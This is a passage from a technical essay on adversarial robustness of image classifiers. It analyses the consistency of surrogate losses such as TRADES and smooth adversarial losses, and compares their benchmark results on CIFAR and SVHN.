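A smaller ρ helps on these two points but not in general. If ρ = 0.01 and the points are moved to 53° and 127°, only directions within about 0.13° of 0° are robust on both. Those directions have a loss of at least 0.67, again compared with 0.10.

The same arrangement is a counterexample for any continuous loss φ of the margin, at any fixed γ between 0 and 1. As the points move towards the angle at which no direction is robust on both, the robust directions' margins before the attack shrink to γ, so by continuity their losses approach φ(γ). If φ is lower at some larger margin, turning towards the heavier point lowers the average loss, provided the lighter point has little enough weight. If φ isn't lower at any larger margin, a single data point is enough,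 because a direction with a margin of exactly γ has as low a loss as any robust direction but isn't robust. An attack on these models only shifts the margin by γ, so the argument also covers worst-case losses.

The failure depends on the fixed length. In their 2023 paper, Awasthi and colleagues cite the theorem as a result about linear models without mentioning this restriction. Suppose that H contains every positive multiple of its functions and that their scores are continuous. As t grows, the adversarial max ρ-margin loss of t·h tends to 0 on each example that h classifies robustly and stays at 1 on all others, so its average tends to the robust error of h. The lowest surrogate risk in H therefore equals the lowest robust error in H, and the excess robust error is again at most the excess loss.

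The adversarial max ρ-margin loss is therefore H-consistent on every distribution for linear models with unrestricted weights, and for networks with an unrestricted last layer. On the two points at 50° and 130°, weights of length 5 in direction 0° raise the margin under attack to 0.21, above ρ = 0.2, so the loss is zero. Scaling the weights doesn't have the same effect on the constrained loss with three or more classes, because a wrong label with a positive score adds 1 to that loss at any scale, even when the true label scores higher.

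## What do the smooth adversarial losses guarantee?

If a smooth adversarial loss is low, the robust error is low too. But minimising such a loss doesn't always minimise the robust error, and on some data it does worse than minimising adversarial cross-entropy. These losses add an ordinary loss at the unperturbed input to a penalty on how much an attack can change the scores. In 2023, Awasthi and colleagues derived one from the sum loss and called the training algorithm PSAL. Mao and colleagues derived another from the comp-sum loss, for an algorithm called ADV-COMP-SUM.

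### From a worst case to a penalty

Let D(x) be the list of the n − 1 differences h(x, y) − h(x, y′) between the true label's score and its rivals' scores. The largest change that an attack can cause in this list, measured by Euclidean length, is

V(h, x, y) = max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ} ‖D(x′) − D(x)‖₂.

For the sum loss, the derivation starts from the adversarial sum loss with Φ_ρ, which has a proven bound:

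1. The adversarial loss equals the loss at x plus the increase that the best attack causes.
2. Φ_ρ is never steeper than 1/ρ, so this increase is at most 1/ρ times the sum of the absolute changes in D.
3. A sum of n − 1 absolute values is at most √(n − 1) times their Euclidean length. The increase is therefore at most ν·V if ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ.
4. In the loss at x, a convex function Φ that is never smaller can replace Φ_ρ. Awasthi and colleagues use log₂(1 + exp(−t/ρ)) and exp(−t/ρ).

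The result is the smooth adversarial sum loss:

Σ_{y′ ≠ y} Φ(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) + ν·V(h, x, y).

In the comp-sum loss, the function Φ^τ surrounds the sum. Its slope is never above 1, so it can't magnify the increase, and the same steps give

Φ^τ( Σ_{y′ ≠ y} exp((h(x, y′) − h(x, y))/ρ) ) + ν·V(h, x, y).

With τ = ρ = 1, the first term is cross-entropy at the unperturbed input. Suppose an image has scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first label is true, and the worst attack changes the scores to 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The differences between the first score and the other two fall from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1.5, so V is 1.12. With ν = 1, the smooth loss is 0.41 + 1.12 = 1.53, while the adversarial cross-entropy is 0.80. The penalty would be just as large if the differences rose by the same amounts, even though that would help the true label.

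The main argument for these losses is that they are easier to optimise. The smooth comp-sum loss has a non-zero gradient for badly misclassified examples, where Φ_ρ is flat, and it is convex in the scores for τ up to 1. When ν is large enough, it is also never smaller than the ρ-margin loss, which has a proven bound, so a low smooth loss implies a low ρ-margin loss.

### The same form as TRADES

TRADES also adds a penalty to an ordinary loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced it for two classes and extended it heuristically to more. If q(x, y) is the softmax probability of label y, the multiclass version is

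−log q(x, y) + (1/λ) · max_{x′} [ −Σ_j q(x, j) log q(x′, j) ].

Here 1/λ plays the role of ν, but the penalty depends on probabilities instead of scores. If an attack lowers a two-class score difference from 10 to 5, V is 5, while the cross-entropy between the two outputs is only 0.007. An older method, adversarial logit pairing, is closer to the smooth losses because it penalises the distance between the network's scores at x and x′. However, it chooses x′ to maximise the ordinary loss, not the distance.

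The attack search needs a random starting point for both penalties. V is zero at x′ = x, and Zhang and colleagues note that the gradient of the TRADES penalty vanishes there, so they start from a slightly perturbed input.

### Reading the corollary

Mao and colleagues obtain their guarantee by putting the smooth loss into the bound for the adversarial comp-sum ρ-margin loss. Let R_S(h) be the average smooth loss, and let R̃\*(H) and M̃(H) be the lowest risk and the gap of the ρ-margin loss. With the constant corrected as before, the corollary is

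R_γ(h) − R_γ\*(H) ≤ ( R_S(h) − R̃\*(H) + M̃(H) ) / Φ^τ(1) − M_γ(H).

They describe this as similar to the guarantee for the ρ-margin loss, but here the bracket subtracts the minimum of the ρ-margin loss from the smooth loss. The smooth loss may never get that low, so the right side can stay well above zero even for a classifier that minimises the smooth loss exactly.

One input with label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is enough to show this. Let τ = ρ = 1:

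- The lowest ρ-margin loss is 0.3 · log 2 ≈ 0.208.
- The lowest smooth loss is the entropy of the two probabilities, about 0.611. A classifier attains it by giving these probabilities everywhere, which makes V zero.
- Both gaps are zero, so the bound allows an excess robust error of (0.611 − 0.208)/0.693 ≈ 0.58.

This classifier always predicts the more probable label, so its true excess is zero.

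Inserting the earlier formulas for the lowest conditional risks makes the corollary easier to interpret. If no input has more than two possible labels, it reduces to

R_γ(h) ≤ R_S(h) / Φ^τ(1).

With more labels, the right side is somewhat smaller. So the corollary essentially caps the robust error, like the log 2 bound for adversarial cross-entropy, and doesn't compare the classifier with the best one in H.

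Adversarial cross-entropy satisfies the same inequality. Since exp(−t) is always at least Φ₁(t), adversarial cross-entropy is always at least as large as the adversarial comp-sum ρ-margin loss with τ = ρ = 1. It can therefore replace the smooth loss in the corollary, and it gives the same 0.58 in the example. But adversarial cross-entropy is inconsistent, so an inequality of this form can't establish consistency.

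When τ = ρ = 1 and ν ≥ 1, the cap from adversarial cross-entropy is at least as good as the one from the smooth loss. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to each score difference is minus that rival's softmax probability. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so an attack that changes D by V raises the cross-entropy by at most V. The smooth loss is therefore never smaller than adversarial cross-entropy.

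Zhang and colleagues' theorem for TRADES bounds the robust error minus the lowest error *without* an attack, using the excess ordinary loss and the penalty. In the example with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the logistic loss in base 2 and λ = 0.1 give a bound of about 0.001, much better than 0.58. But when the attack makes errors unavoidable, as in the two-point example from the start, this bound can't approach zero either. Awasthi and colleagues also object that the theorem covers only two classes and only the set of all measurable functions.

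### How large ν has to be

For ten classes and ρ = 1, the condition ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ requires ν to be at least 3. Mao and colleagues state this condition but train with ν = ρ = 1. Awasthi and colleagues use the same values for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For CIFAR-100 they use ν = 6 and ρ = 0.3, but the condition requires ν to be at least about 33. Their corollary requires only ν ≥ 1/ρ when the auxiliary function is Φ_ρ, which these values satisfy, but the derivation in their appendix includes the factor √(n − 1).

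The factor matters for the sum loss. Suppose the true label's score is 1 higher than each of the other nine, and the worst attack reduces all nine differences to zero. The adversarial ρ-margin sum loss is then 9. With the logistic Φ and ν = 1, the smooth loss is 4.07 + 3 = 7.07, so it is no longer an upper bound on the sum loss.

For the comp-sum loss, the condition is stricter than necessary, because Φ^τ flattens as more rivals add to the sum. With τ = 1, the smooth loss is at least the ρ-margin loss whenever ν ≥ 1/(2ρ), for any number of classes. Mao and colleagues report results for τ = 0.4, where ten classes require ν ≥ 1.19 at ρ = 1, so their ν = 1 is slightly too small. For example, if nine leads of 0.25 fall to zero, the smooth loss is 4.89, below the ρ-margin loss of 4.97.

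The simple cap on robust error survives these smaller values. Suppose an attack succeeds because a rival that trailed the true label by a catches up. Then V is at least a, and the smooth comp-sum loss is at least

Φ^τ(exp(−a/ρ)) + νa.

For τ up to 2, this is at least Φ^τ(1) if ν ≥ 2^(−τ)/ρ. At τ = 0.4 and ρ = 1, the condition is ν ≥ 0.76. Setting ν = 1 satisfies it, so the robust error is at most 1.16 times the average smooth loss for any number of classes.

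The PSAL experiments also depart from the theory by using the squared Euclidean length. Awasthi and colleagues justify this by moving the penalty into a constraint and squaring it there. But the training objective averages the penalty over examples, and an average of squares isn't the square of an average, so the two problems are not generally equivalent. In their CIFAR-10 settings, the loss is still at least 0.89 on every example where an attack succeeds, so the robust error is at most 1.12 times the average loss.

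### Where minimising the smooth loss fails

The smooth comp-sum loss fails when labels are equally likely, as adversarial cross-entropy does. In the tied-label example with two classes, the score difference of h_a changes from a to −a, so V is 2a. With τ = ρ = ν = 1 and a = 0.001, the smooth loss is 0.695, close to its minimum of 0.693, but the robust error is 1, well above its minimum of 1/2. With n classes, V is at most a√(n + 2), which also goes to 0 as a → 0. The loss fails in this way for every τ up to 2, including 0.4.

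TRADES can avoid this failure. Its penalty is a cross-entropy between two outputs, which is large when both outputs are uncertain, even if they are identical. If 1/λ is above 1, equal probabilities therefore don't minimize the loss for two equally likely labels. At 1/λ = 6, one of the values Zhang and colleagues use, probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 everywhere give a loss of 2.55, while any classifier whose leading label changes within the ball has a loss of at least 7 · log 2 ≈ 4.85. But subtracting the entropy of the output at x turns the penalty into a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Equal probabilities are then optimal again, and the failure returns.

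On robustly separable data, the result depends on the hypothesis set. If the set contains all measurable functions, the scores can be constant on each ball and the leads can grow without limit. V is then zero and the smooth loss tends to zero, so the cap implies that the robust error also tends to zero.

Linear models can't keep their scores constant while separating the data. For two classes, V is γ times the length of the weight vector, so longer weights reduce the first term but increase the penalty. Take the earlier data in the plane: 45% at (1, 0) and 5% at (0, 0.3) with label 1, the mirror images with label 2, and γ = 0.1. With τ = ρ = ν = 1 and unrestricted weights, the smooth loss is lowest at

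s(x) = 2.09x₁ + 0.30x₂.

The margin at (0, 0.3) is 0.09 without an attack, but an attack can lower it by 0.21. The robust error is 10%, although some linear classifiers have a robust error of zero. Squaring the penalty and using the base-2 logistic function, as in PSAL, also gives an error of 10%.

Adversarial cross-entropy is H-consistent for the same models and data, because lengthening the weights in a robust direction brings its loss to zero. But in the smooth loss, the penalty is already 5 when the weights have length 50.

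### Two examples against TRADES

Awasthi and colleagues compare TRADES with a smooth loss on two problems, both with γ = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm and linear models whose weights have length one. V then equals γ for every direction of the weights, so the penalty is constant and minimising the smooth loss means minimising only its first term, without an attack. In these examples, that term uses Φ_ρ rather than one of the convex functions.

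The first problem is robustly separable. Label 1 occurs at (0.994, −0.109) and (0, −0.109), and label 2 at their mirror images through the origin. Only directions between about 66.5° and 90° below the horizontal axis are robust on all four points. As the share of data at the outer two points approaches 100%, the best direction for TRADES approaches 6° below the axis, the direction of the outer point with label 1.

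They set ρ to 0.109, exactly the largest margin that the two inner points can have. The ρ-margin loss is then zero only at 90°, which is a robust direction. The convex losses used in training don't have a flat part that starts at this margin, so they continue to reward larger margins on the outer points. If the outer points hold 90% of the data, the results are:

| Loss | Best direction below the axis | Robust error |
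|---|---|---|
| Smooth, ρ-margin function, ρ = 0.109 | 90° | 0 |
| Smooth, logistic function, ρ = 0.109 | 56° | 10% |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 7° | 10% |

The second problem isn't separable. The inputs are spread evenly around the unit circle. Label 1 is certain on the right half, label 2 is certain in the lower left quadrant, and both are equally likely in the upper left quadrant. The most robust direction is 5.7° above the horizontal axis and has a robust error of 17.3%.

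The TRADES penalty is the same in every direction because the inputs are spread evenly. Setting the derivative of the remaining logistic loss to zero gives cos t = 3 sin t, where t is the angle of the weights. The solution is t = 18.4°, with a robust error of 20.8%. The smooth loss with the logistic function leads to the same equation for every ρ and ν, so it gives the same classifier as TRADES.

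With Φ_ρ, the direction that minimizes the loss instead satisfies sin t = ρ/3. The most robust direction has sin t = γ = 0.1, so the two directions match only when ρ = 0.3, the value that Awasthi and colleagues choose. At ρ = 0.6, the minimizing direction is t = 11.5°, and its robust error is 18.9%.

The two examples show that TRADES can fail, but the smooth loss's advantage comes from using Φ_ρ and choosing ρ for each distribution. Neither carries over to the convex versions that the algorithms train. Zhong also notes that Bao, Scott and Sugiyama proved that convex surrogates are not calibrated for linear models under attack.

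Even with Φ_ρ, adding the penalty can destroy consistency over all measurable functions. Let γ = 1, and put three points on a line:

- 37% of the data at 0 with label 1
- 26% at 1.5 with label 2
- 37% at 3 with label 2

The lowest robust error is 26%. A classifier attains it by predicting label 1 to the left of 1.5 and label 2 from 1.5 onward. This classifier is robust at both outer points, but its label changes inside the middle point's ball, so the middle point counts as an error.

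With ν = 1/ρ, the smooth loss at the middle point is 2 if the outer points have full margins of ρ, because the penalty keeps growing with the change in scores after the example counts as an error. Smaller margins at the outer points don't lower the total, so every classifier that is robust at both has an average loss of at least 0.52. Predicting label 2 everywhere with a lead of ρ has an average loss of only 0.37, but a robust error of 37%. The adversarial ρ-margin loss, which lacks the penalty, reaches its minimum of 0.26 at the most robust classifier.

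## Do the guarantees show in trained networks?

In 2023, networks trained with the smooth losses were slightly more robust than networks trained with TRADES. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the smooth losses aren't consistent either. Since then, training on generated images has raised robust accuracy far more than changing the loss has. Adversarial cross-entropy is also an unreliable way to compare two networks, because the one with the lower loss can be less robust.

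### PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM against TRADES

Awasthi and colleagues compared PSAL with TRADES, and Mao and colleagues did the same for ADV-COMP-SUM. Both groups followed the settings of Gowal and colleagues (2020), who had used TRADES to reach the best robust accuracy then known without extra training data. The networks are wide residual networks such as WRN-70-16, which has 70 layers and a widening factor of 16.

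The training attack took ten gradient steps from a random start, with γ = 8/255 in the maximum norm. To avoid robust overfitting, both groups measured robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images with a 40-step attack on the margin and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. They used no extra or generated images and averaged each result over three runs.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on unperturbed images and then under AutoAttack. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

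| Dataset and network | TRADES | PSAL | ADV-COMP-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 / 57.05 | 86.63 / 57.46 | 86.16 / 57.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 / 56.70 | 86.71 / 57.13 | 85.59 / 57.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 / 55.19 | 86.07 / 55.66 | 84.50 / 55.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 / 29.93 | 62.25 / 30.63 | 63.10 / 31.05 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 / 57.84 | 94.31 / 58.08 | 93.98 / 58.13 |

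Both smooth losses were more accurate than TRADES in all five settings, with and without an attack, so they didn't just improve one kind of accuracy at the expense of the other. But the gains under attack are small. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, ADV-COMP-SUM leads by 0.72 points, or 72 of the 10,000 test images. Using a larger network helps more. With TRADES, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 1.86 points.

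The gains on the two CIFAR datasets are larger than the variation between runs, but those on SVHN could be due to chance. PSAL's lead on SVHN is 0.24 points, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.19 over three runs. Awasthi and colleagues measured it on 5,000 images, so the lead amounts to 12 images.

The leads also shrink when the attack gets stronger. Under the 40-step attack on the margin, ADV-COMP-SUM was 1.45 points ahead of TRADES on the largest CIFAR-10 network, twice its lead under AutoAttack. PSAL's lead fell from 2.72 points to 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.11 to 0.24 on SVHN. This may be because the smooth losses penalise changes in the scores, which could leave the weaker attack with less useful gradients. An attack stronger than AutoAttack might reduce the leads further.

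### Why the gains are weak evidence about consistency

Consistency does not explain the gains from the smooth losses, which fail on tied labels just as adversarial cross-entropy does. TRADES can avoid that failure when its penalty has enough weight. Neither comparison includes a network trained with the adversarial max or constrained ρ-margin loss, the two that are consistent over all measurable functions.

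Adversarial cross-entropy is missing from the controlled comparison too. Both papers list a WRN-34-20 that Rice and colleagues (2020) trained with adversarial cross-entropy and early stopping. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.42%, 3.28 points less than TRADES reached with the same architecture. But the TRADES network also had weight averaging and carefully tuned settings, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the loss.

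Training time is another confounder. PSAL was trained for 800 epochs and ADV-COMP-SUM for 400, but the two papers report identical TRADES results, including the standard deviations, so TRADES can't have had the same training time as both methods.

The gain may come from a better penalty, whether or not the loss has an H-consistency bound. Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.4 but report similar results for other common values, including τ = 1. At τ = 1 and ρ = 1, the first term of the smooth loss is ordinary cross-entropy, as in TRADES. The two losses then differ only in the penalty, which acts on scores in the smooth loss and on probabilities in TRADES.

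The networks are also far from the limit that consistency describes. The best ADV-COMP-SUM network misclassifies at least 42.2% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. Since the robust error is at most 1.16 times the smooth loss at these settings, the average smooth loss on the attacked test images is at least 0.36. If the images come from a robustly separable distribution, as Awasthi and colleagues argue, the lowest possible loss over all measurable functions is zero. As Frank points out, consistency doesn't determine how fast the robust error falls as the loss approaches its minimum.

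Much of that distance may be due to generalisation from training images to new ones, which Mao and colleagues name as a key remaining issue. A consistent loss doesn't solve this, because consistency concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, not over a finite training set. Early stopping is a further complication because it selects a checkpoint by its robust accuracy, so the selected network may not have the lowest loss.

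A more direct experiment would use data on which the theory predicts a difference. For example, one could randomly assign one of two labels to each image in a group, so that no classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 on them. Networks trained with a consistent loss should approach 1/2 as their loss approaches its minimum, while a network trained with adversarial cross-entropy could end up anywhere between 1/2 and 1. Cross-entropy might still do well, because inconsistency only means that some sequences of classifiers approach the minimum loss without approaching the minimum robust error, and gradient descent may not follow one of them.

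### How robust accuracy has risen since

The results above are now well behind. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Le and colleagues attacked 18 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of trained networks with a leaderboard. Several of the papers behind these networks name the source of their gains in the title:

- Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept the TRADES loss and added training images generated by a diffusion model.
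- Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, also used generated images but reworked the TRADES penalty.
- Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how robustness grows with the scale of training.
- Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIR*, used masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

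The next table gives the accuracy of some of these networks under the margin-based attack that came within half a point of AutoAttack in the earlier comparison.

| Dataset and γ | Network | Unperturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Cui and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 92.16 | 67.84 |
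| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.86 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Cui and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 73.85 | 39.43 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 72.58 | 38.91 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Xu and colleagues, Swin-L | 78.62 | 60.02 |

The first network listed for each dataset is the most robust of those that Le and colleagues attacked, but they covered only part of the leaderboard. Still, the figures are enough to compare the size of different effects. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES had a robust accuracy of 55.19% without generated images and about 67% with them, a gain of some 12 points. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 with generated images adds 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. The reworked penalty of Cui and colleagues adds only 0.4 and 0.5 points. (Other training settings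 may differ as well, so these are rough estimates.)

The largest gain came from more data, with a loss that has no H-consistency guarantee. This fits the view that generalisation was the main obstacle. The choice of loss could still be important, because its effect may be small far from the minimum and grow as networks get closer to it.

Adversarial training now also reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. A WRN-28-10 trained without attacks classified 94.78% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, about one percentage point more than the most robust network in the table, but it classified no images correctly under attack.

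All these figures assume the same limit for every image. Le and colleagues also consider an attacker who may change some images by more than γ, as long as the root mean square of the changes across all images stays within γ. Such an attacker can leave alone the images that are hardest to attack and make larger changes to others. Under this attack, the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network falls from 73.82% to 42.57%.

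### Does a lower loss mean a more robust network?

A trained network with a lower adversarial cross-entropy can be less accurate than one with a higher value, even without an attack. On the same data, a network with a loss of 0.7 can misclassify every example while another with a loss of 1.7 classifies them all correctly.

One data point is enough to show this. Let its label be certain, let there be ten classes, and let both networks give the same probabilities throughout the ball, so that an attack changes nothing:

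| Network | True label | Other labels | Cross-entropy | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.09 each | 1.66 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 for one, 0 for the rest | 0.71 | 1 |

The zero stands for a negligible probability. Network A's predictions have low confidence but are always correct. Network B assigns the true label more probability than Network A does, but it misclassifies because it assigns a wrong label slightly more.

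By the first theorem of Le and colleagues, mentioned earlier, a loss ranks every pair of classifiers by robust error, on every finite set of weighted data points and at every radius, exactly when it has the form

ℓ = b_y + a · (zero-one loss), with a > 0.

The constant b_y may depend on the true label y. This is harmless because an attack changes inputs, not labels, so these constants add the same amount to every classifier's average loss.

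The proof rules out all other losses by constructing pairs of networks that they misrank. One requirement is that the loss be the same for all correct predictions of a given label, which is not true of cross-entropy. With two classes, a network that gives the true label a probability of 0.55 everywhere makes no mistakes and has a loss of 0.598. A network that gives the true label 0.99 on 30% of the data and 0.45 on the rest is wrong 70% of the time, but its loss is only 0.562, because its very confident correct predictions offset its many narrow mistakes.

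Second, all mistakes on a given label must have the same loss. Otherwise a network that makes many mistakes with a small loss can have a lower average loss than one that makes a few with a large loss. With cross-entropy, the loss on a mistake is 0.80 if the true label has a probability of 0.45, but 4.61 if it has a probability of 0.01. A network that makes the first kind of mistake on 60% of the data therefore has a lower average loss than one that makes the second kind on 40%, if both are confident and correct on the rest.

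Finally, the extra penalty for a mistake must be the same for every label. If the loss penalizes mistakes on label 1 twice as much as mistakes on label 2, a network can lower the loss by making fewer mistakes on label 1 and more on label 2.

### How wrong the ranking can be

A second theorem shows that the misranking can be almost as bad as possible. It applies to any loss for which, at some input and true label,

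lowest loss of a correct prediction < lowest loss of a mistake ≤ highest loss of a correct prediction.

The three values are limits that the loss may approach without reaching. For cross-entropy they are 0, log 2 and log n, so the condition holds for any number of classes. Therefore, for every radius, there are data on which a classifier with robust error arbitrarily close to 1 has a lower adversarial loss than a classifier with zero robust error.

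With three or more classes, a single point like the one above already gives robust errors of exactly 1 and 0. With two classes it can't, because a prediction is correct exactly when its cross-entropy is below log 2. Le and colleagues' proof therefore uses two points. Put 99% of the data at 0 and 1% at 3γ, all with label 1, and compare these classifiers:

- The first predicts label 1 with a very large lead everywhere except at the point γ, where label 2 leads by 0.001. It makes no mistakes without an attack, but the adversary can move 99% of the data to γ. Its adversarial cross-entropy is 0.99 · 0.6936 ≈ 0.687.
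- The second predicts label 1 everywhere with a lead of 0.01. No attack succeeds, but its adversarial cross-entropy is 0.688.

The first classifier has the lower loss despite a robust error of 99%, because its near-zero loss on the remaining 1% of the data outweighs the tiny difference in loss between narrowly wrong and narrowly correct predictions.

### Ranking is a stricter requirement than consistency

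Adversarial cross-entropy is consistent on the data in both examples. Every label is certain and the classes don't overlap, so the lowest loss is zero, and the log 2 bound implies that the robust error approaches zero as the loss does. The misranked classifiers all have losses near log 2 or above, where the bound guarantees almost nothing. Consistency constrains only classifiers with losses close to the minimum, so it doesn't ensure that the loss ranks every pair of classifiers correctly.

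If a network has an adversarial cross-entropy of 0.07, the log 2 bound means its robust error is at most about 10%. Choosing it over a network with a higher loss can therefore lower robust accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, whatever the data.

Even a loss that is consistent on every distribution can rank a worse classifier above a better one. The adversarial max ρ-margin loss is consistent over all measurable functions, but it meets the condition of the second theorem. A classifier that is correct everywhere by a margin of 0.01ρ has a loss of 0.99, while one that is wrong on 98% of the data and correct by a margin of ρ on the other 2% has a loss of 0.98. This doesn't contradict consistency, which only concerns classifiers whose loss approaches the minimum, because both losses are far from the minimum of zero.

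A loss that misranks two networks is not H-consistent when H contains only those two. For example, if H contains only networks A and B from the table, minimising adversarial cross-entropy selects B. A loss can therefore be H-consistent for every H and every finite set of data points only if it never misranks a pair. By the first theorem, only the zero-one loss meets this condition, up to a positive factor and constants for each label. Every useful training loss is inconsistent for some hypothesis sets, which is why the positive results above need conditions on H.

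Such failures also occur outside artificial pairs. Le and colleagues cite a proof by Ben-David and colleagues (2012) that, without an attack, a linear classifier that minimises a convex surrogate can have an error rate close to 1 when another linear classifier's is close to zero.

### Pairs of CIFAR-10 networks

Le and colleagues looked for reversals in practice by comparing eight other networks from RobustBench with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 they had used to compare attacks. Over the full test set of 10,000 images, one of the eight had a higher robust accuracy and a higher adversarial cross-entropy than the ResNet-18. This held for all three kinds of attack budget they tried, including the usual one with the same limit for every image.

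A second experiment compares the networks in each of the eight pairs on a single test image chosen for that pair. One network misclassifies the image even without an attack, so its robust error is 1. The other correctly classifies the image and every altered version that the search returned, so its measured robust error is 0. In all eight pairs, the network that misclassifies the image has the lower cross-entropy.

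Le and colleagues selected these images to produce reversals, so the second experiment shows that such images exist but not how common they are. In both experiments, the search looks for nearby misclassified inputs, and the reported cross-entropy is the highest among the inputs it found, not the highest in the whole ball. In the second experiment, this value always comes from the unperturbed image, even though some small perturbation would normally raise the loss unless the loss is constant around that image. A search that maximised cross-entropy could therefore change some of the reversals.

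There is a simpler reason to expect reversals between real networks. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes, and the worst-case margins are as follows:

| Network | Worst-case margins | Robust accuracy | Adversarial cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 on 60% of the data, −1 on the rest | 60% | 0.713 |
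| C, scores multiplied by 0.4 | 0.4 on 60%, −0.4 on the rest | 60% | 0.673 |
| D | 0.4 on 55%, −0.4 on the rest | 55% | 0.693 |

Network C is more robust than D but has a higher loss until its scores are rescaled. Choosing the best scale for each network on held-out data before comparing losses would remove this kind of reversal but not others, since networks can still differ in how their margins are spread over the data.

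A safer way to choose between trained networks is to estimate robust accuracy directly with a strong attack on the margin. Both 2023 comparisons selected checkpoints this way, although they trained the networks with a surrogate loss.
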